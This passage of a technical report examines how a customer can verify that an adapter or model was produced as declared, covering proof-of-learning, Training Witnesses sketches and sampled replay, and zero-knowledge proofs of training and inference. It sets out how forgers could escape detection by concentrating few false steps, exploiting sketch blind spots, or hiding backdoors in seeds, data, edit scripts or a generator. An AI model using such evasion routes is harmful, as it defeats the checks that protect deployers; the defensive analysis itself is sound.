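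A compute threshold is a poor measure of these changes, since neither Astra's edit to Qwen nor a merge that produces an unsafe model from safe parents involves any training. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), regulators are to judge significance case by case, which leaves some room to count an important change that takes little compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room, since it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

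It is also unclear how to count the compute behind a generated adapter. Someone trained the hypernetwork before the insurer placed its order, and that training shaped the result. Counting all of that compute for every customer would seem excessive, but leaving it out would imply that the adapter took almost no compute to make.

The threshold applies only to other companies that modify a model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that later changes by the original provider, or on its behalf, are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. So if the base model's developer had generated the adapter, the developer's existing duties would still apply.

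A modifier that does become a provider has duties only for its modification. For ordinary fine-tuning, the summary of training content would describe the new data. For the insurer's adapter, the summary could describe the manuals, the millions of passages that trained the hypernetwork, or both. A summary of the manuals alone would leave out much of what an auditor needs.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, and whether they apply depends on how a company uses a model. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these rules. For now, the rules on general-purpose models would probably not oblige the vendor to produce a record like the one above, so the insurer should require one in its contract.

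## Proofs that declared steps produced the weights

Even a complete signed record contains only the vendor's account of what it did. The insurer could check that account by repeating every step, but for a long training run this takes as much computation as the original. Methods that require less computation from the insurer either repeat a random sample of the steps or require the vendor to supply a mathematical proof that it ran them correctly. Researchers designed most of these methods for training runs with thousands of steps, whereas a hypernetwork produces a finished adapter in one step.

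### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and logs the data it used in between. A checker loads one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next copy and compares the results. Because machines round differently, the checker has to accept small differences.

That tolerance leaves room for forgery. The substitute batches that Thudi and colleagues found reproduce a training step to within a small error, which may be small enough to pass. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds that trainers can manipulate such logs or cherry-pick what goes into them.

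Saving the copies also takes a lot of storage. AdamW, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, one copy of the weights and averages takes about 80 gigabytes, so a run with 100 saved copies needs about 8 terabytes.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace most of these copies with short fingerprints. They treat a training run as a chain of steps,

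$$(\theta_{i+1},\,s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i,\,s_i,\,d_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weights, $s_i$ is the optimiser state (such as AdamW's running averages), $d_i$ is the batch of data and $f$ is the declared update program.

Before each step, software on the trainer's computer records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the data. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state. It then hashes these entries together with a one-time number for the run and turns the result into a random number between 0 and 1. If that number is below 0.01, the software replays the step and compares the results. The trainer therefore has to commit to the outcome of a step before learning whether the software will replay it. Finally, the software signs the entry and links it to the previous one with a hash.

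The fingerprint of the weights is called a sketch. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix $Q$ that has few columns, and hashes the product. Suppose one row of a weight matrix is (2, 1) and $Q$ is the single column (0.6, 0.8). The product for that row is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If someone changes the first weight to 2.1, the product becomes 2.06. Changing the row to (2.4, 0.7) leaves the product at 2, so a forger can avoid detection, but only by altering both weights. In general, if $Q$ has $l$ columns, an edit that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least $l+1$ weights in every row it changes.

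Sketches also link consecutive steps, because the weights at the end of step 7 must have the same sketch as the weights at the start of step 8. The customer can compute the sketch of the delivered model and look for it in the record.

The software fingerprints the data by hashing every run of a fixed number of tokens in each batch. Anyone with a passage of text can hash it the same way and look for matches to find out whether the trainer used it. If nothing matches, that is evidence that the trainer did not use that exact passage, but the trainer could still have used a paraphrase, which would have different hashes.

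### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes. They also limit the chance that a dishonest run passes. If at least $k$ steps are false,

$$\Pr[\text{the record passes}] \le \Big(1-\frac{p\,g}{N}\Big)^{k}$$

apart from a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. Here $p$ is the chance of replaying a step, $N$ is the number of weights, and $g$ is the smallest number of weights that a forger can alter without changing the sketch.

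This formula covers the worst case. If a false step changes the sketch, any replay detects it, so the step goes undetected with probability $1-p$. If the forger stays in the blind spot and leaves the optimiser state correct, the replay compares only one randomly chosen weight, which may not be among the altered ones. For example, if $g$ is 22, the model has 2.02 billion weights, 1% of steps are replayed and 500 steps are false, the theorem guarantees only about a 1 in 18 million chance of catching the forger.

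Experiments are more encouraging. On a model with 100 million weights, the researchers tried to change the model's answers to chosen texts while keeping the sketch the same and preserving normal behaviour. The sketch detected every altered model they report. The sketch matters most when an edit changes few weights. Astra's edit altered 0.016% of Qwen's weights, so comparing one random weight would miss an edit of that size 99.98% of the time, and detection would depend on the sketch.

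With the method, training a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without it. A single processor core can check the record without storing all of it.

### Trust in the program that keeps the record

The replays run on the trainer's computer, so the customer has to trust the program that selects the steps and signs the results, which Liu and Sharma call the attestor. Their theorem assumes that cryptography protects the attestor. To save time, their practical version relies on obfuscated code instead, and they assume that the trainer can't copy the attestor's secrets or change what it does. A trainer who did either could sign a false record.

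Liu and Sharma gave the software to an agent running the language model Kimi K3 and told it to forge a record. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence of security, and they acknowledge that they did not do a full professional audit. A vendor with a financial motive could spend months on the same task. The insurer would have better evidence if the attestor ran in trusted hardware, or if the vendor kept enough data for the insurer to repeat the sampled steps itself.

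The proof does not cover the starting weights. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has them and would notice if they contained a large amount of undeclared information. The results on undetectable backdoors show that a trainer can hide a backdoor in the choice of random starting weights, and that inspecting those weights would not reveal it.

### How many false steps escape

If a replay always exposes a false step and the software replays each step independently with probability $p$, then $k$ false steps all go undetected with probability $(1-p)^k$.

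| False steps | Escape if 1% of steps are replayed | Escape if 10% are replayed | Escape if all are replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically 0% | 0% |

If a verifier replays 1% of steps at random, a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time, and 500 false steps all go undetected with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The verifier has a 95% chance of catching a forger only if the forger made at least 299 false steps.

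The formula doesn't include the length of the training run, so an attacker benefits from making few false steps even in a long run. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. If a trainer secretly added one document to each of 250 steps, the whole attack would escape detection 8% of the time. With five documents in each of 50 steps, it would escape 61% of the time. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning, but they spread their attacks evenly over the run. Their tests don't establish how well the method would detect an attack concentrated in a few steps, or whether a backdoor learned in so few steps would last.

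### Weights written in one step

The insurer's adapter took only three steps to make: generating it, merging it and editing it. If the vendor's software replayed each step with probability 1%, it would have a 97% chance of replaying none of them. The vendor could run a different hypernetwork from the declared one and would probably not be caught.

A vendor can also keep trying until a false step escapes replay. Liu and Sharma's rules treat an abandoned run as a failure, and repeating a long training run is expensive anyway, but generating an adapter takes about a second. If the customer doesn't count attempts, a vendor facing a 50% chance of replay would need two attempts on average to get a false step through.

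The links between steps still catch some forms of cheating. If the vendor generated and recorded the declared adapter but replaced it with another before the merge, the sketch at the end of the generation step would not match the sketch at the start of the merge, and the insurer would notice without replaying anything. But if the vendor used the wrong hypernetwork and accurately recorded its output, the sketches would match and only a replay could expose the false step.

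A checker should always replay a generation step. This is practical because there is only one, and it takes far less computation than training. The same applies to merges and edits. Training the hypernetwork itself can involve many thousands of steps, so it makes more sense to replay a random sample of them.

Using Training Witnesses for generation would also require a change to the record. Liu and Sharma limit the size of the update program $f$, because otherwise a trainer could store undeclared data in it. A hypernetwork may contain a lot of learned information, so treating it as part of the program would defeat this limit. The record should instead list the hypernetwork's weights as an input, with their own hash and history.

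### How a proof can be easier to check than the computation

Replaying a step requires the weights and data, which a vendor may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the step was carried out as declared without revealing them, and checking the proof can be much faster than repeating the computation.

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1979 gives an idea of how this is possible. Suppose a vendor claims that

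$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

To check the product without multiplying the matrices, the customer picks a random list of numbers, say (1, 2). Multiplying it by the second matrix gives (17, 23), and multiplying that by the first gives (63, 143). The claimed product also turns (1, 2) into (63, 143), so it passes. If the vendor had written 51 instead of 50, the claimed product would have given (63, 145) and failed. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, this test needs about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way needs 69 billion.

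Modern proof systems use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, to check matrix products through commitments, so the customer doesn't need to see the matrices. For functions such as tanh, the vendor proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

These systems work with whole numbers and usually keep only the remainder after division by a prime $p$, so two different numbers can match. If $p$ were 31, for example, 35 and 4 would count as equal. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion and proves limits on every intermediate result, so that a cheating vendor can't exploit these false matches.

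### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A proof of training has to cover the forward pass, the gradients and the weight update. Liang, Guo and colleagues report in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that the Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system, zkDL, which needs less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights, though that is still very small compared with a language model.

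*Verifiable Fine-Tuning* reduces the work by covering only adapter training. The trainer first publishes hashes of the starting model and the training settings, along with a commitment to the dataset. For each step, the trainer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the gradients and the AdamW update followed the settings, and that only the adapter's matrices $A$ and $B$ changed. The software combines the proofs of all the steps into one.

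The customer sees the hashes and learns whether the training met any declared quotas, such as a limit of 5% on medical examples. The proof hides the training examples, gradients and optimiser states. In a private mode, it also hides which examples were in each batch.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving a training step took 16.8 seconds for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, with texts of 2,048 tokens. The final proof was about 4 megabytes and took less than 200 milliseconds to check. One pass over their 200,000 training examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so proving these steps one after another at rank 8 would take about 15 hours.

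These figures need independent confirmation. The paper doesn't name the base model or give its number of weights, and either could greatly change the figures. Its reference list also gets Kaizen's author names wrong, which is a reason to trust the rest of the paper less.

The proof also allows small errors, because it replaces the usual arithmetic with whole numbers and approximates some functions. The proved models were about 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a standard measure of text prediction. The proof shows only that the examples came from the committed dataset. If that dataset contained poisoned documents, the trainer could still produce a valid proof of training on them.

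zkLLMPoT proves how a finished model scores on test texts, not how it was trained, although its name refers to a "proof of training". The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the trainer can't tailor them to the test. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the computation that the researchers measured took 131 seconds to prove. The score only measures behaviour on the auditor's texts, so a model with a backdoor would pass unless those texts happened to contain the trigger.

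### The cost of proving one forward pass

A hypernetwork makes an adapter without computing gradients, so the relevant systems are those that prove inference, the running of a finished model. These systems have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system, DeepProve, on versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

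Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model. Solberg's system, Sable, also appeared in November 2026.

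| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | Batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU |

The table isn't a fair comparison of speed, because the hardware and the amount of work differ. FlashProve's model, for example, uses only 16 billion of its weights for each token. Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token.

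FlashProve hides the model's weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and is not zero-knowledge. Solberg warns that proofs of this type would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

The proofs from both systems cover a whole-number version of the model, which does not behave exactly like the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher.

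*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by proving randomly chosen parts of the original computation to within rounding error. With the default settings, a response can pass even if just under half of the computation is wrong. That may be enough to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model for the one it advertised, but it is far too loose for generated weights, where changing a tiny share of the numbers can add a backdoor. Lowering the share that can be wrong to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much proving work and still leave plenty of room for an attack.

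### Checking a hypernetwork

If the hypernetwork is public, the insurer can regenerate the adapter itself and doesn't need a cryptographic proof.

If the vendor keeps the hypernetwork secret, it needs to prove that

$$\text{adapter} = H_\phi\big(M_\theta(\text{document})\big)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the base model that computes the hidden states and $H_\phi$ is the hypernetwork. The insurer knows the document, the base model and the adapter, and has only a commitment to the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$. The proof has to cover both networks, because a vendor who could choose the hidden states freely could change the adapter.

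Nobody appears to have published such a proof, but producing one may well be practical. Doc-to-LoRA took about a fifth of a second to generate an adapter for a long document. Proving that step would take about ten seconds if it took 50 times as long as running it, the upper end of Sable's measurements, and up to 19 seconds with FlashProve's overhead.

Rounding is a bigger problem for adapters than for text. A language model's whole-number version often produces the same next word as the original, even though the scores behind that choice differ slightly. An adapter consists of the generating network's raw output numbers, so rounding could change nearly all of them. The vendor would therefore have to deliver the adapter that the generating network's whole-number version produced, and test that adapter's quality separately.

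For a generator that starts from random noise, someone other than the vendor should help choose the seed. In Sable, the seed for choosing words depends on a number that the client supplies, and a weight generator could do the same. The vendor would commit to its generator and a secret number, the customer would send another number, and a hash of the two numbers would become the seed. This would stop the vendor from trying 300 seeds and delivering the worst adapter, if the customer also refused unexplained restarts.

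### Recomputing a merge

A merge is the easiest step to check because it is just arithmetic. Given the input files, the coefficients and the order of operations, the insurer can recompute the merged adapter and compare hashes. Merging two adapters of 38.5 million numbers each takes two multiplications and one addition per merged number. That is about 116 million operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second. For AdaMerging, the insurer would also have to repeat the training that chose the coefficients.

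Some commitments allow arithmetic without being opened, so the author of an input adapter can keep it secret. As a simplified example, let the commitment to a number $x$ be $2^x$. The commitments to 3 and 4 are 8 and 16, and their product, 128, is $2^7$, the commitment to 3 + 4. Real schemes work the same way but add secret randomness and use much larger numbers. An insurer could multiply the commitments to two adapters and check that the result matches the merged file, without seeing either adapter.

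### Replaying a language model's edit

The vendor's editor, GPT-6 Astra, is a closed model. As Song points out, a client would need the weights, the full context and the random seed used to choose the words to reproduce such a model's response, and has none of them. Even with an open model, a small rounding difference can change one word and therefore everything after it.

The edit itself is much easier to check. The insurer can run the recorded script on the merged adapter and compare the result with the delivered file, as outsiders did with the edited Qwen. A match proves that the script made the declared change, whoever wrote the script.

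A proof that a script produced the weights does not explain why the script contains the numbers it does. If the script computes a direction from eight example texts, an auditor can examine the texts and the computation. If it instead loads the same direction from a file and adds it to the weights, it replays just as well, but the auditor can't tell from it why the change was made. Limiting the length of scripts would not solve this. Astra's changes to Qwen's two matrices could be written as one list of 1,024 numbers and two lists of 64, which take up 2,304 bytes at two bytes per number, so even a very short script could contain a backdoor of the same form.

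The provider of a closed model could in principle prove that the model wrote the script. FlashProve hides the weights but does not check random sampling, according to Solberg. Sable checks random sampling but is meant for open models. Song's design is meant to cover both closed models and random sampling, but its default settings accept a response in which just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. This is a risk because one altered line in an editing script could be enough to plant a backdoor.

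### A valid proof from a faulty generator

A proof of generation establishes that a certain generator produced a certain adapter from a certain input. Suppose a vendor builds a backdoored generator that adds the same harmful change to everything it makes:

$$G'(x) = G(x) + \Delta_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The vendor commits to $G'$, runs it on the insurer's manuals and proves that the adapter equals $G'(x)$. The proof passes because the statement is true and a proof system must accept every correctly executed computation. Replaying the step produces the same backdoored adapter.

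*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a program ran as claimed from whether it does what its user wants. Cryptographic proofs can show only that the program ran as claimed.

The insurer could ask for proof of how the vendor trained the hypernetwork. Such a proof would expose undeclared data or a direct edit to the weights, but not poisoned documents in the declared dataset. For Doc-to-LoRA, a complete history would also need evidence about the training of Gemma, which generated the questions in that dataset. At some point, someone has to examine the data or test how the resulting model behaves.

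Committing to one generator for all customers makes some attacks harder. If every customer receives the same commitment, the vendor can't secretly use a tampered generator for the insurer alone, and a fault that one customer finds is a warning to the others. But the shared generator could still contain a backdoor that produces a harmful adapter only when a manual includes the insurer's name. Every customer's proof would be valid, and tests on other companies' documents would not detect the backdoor.
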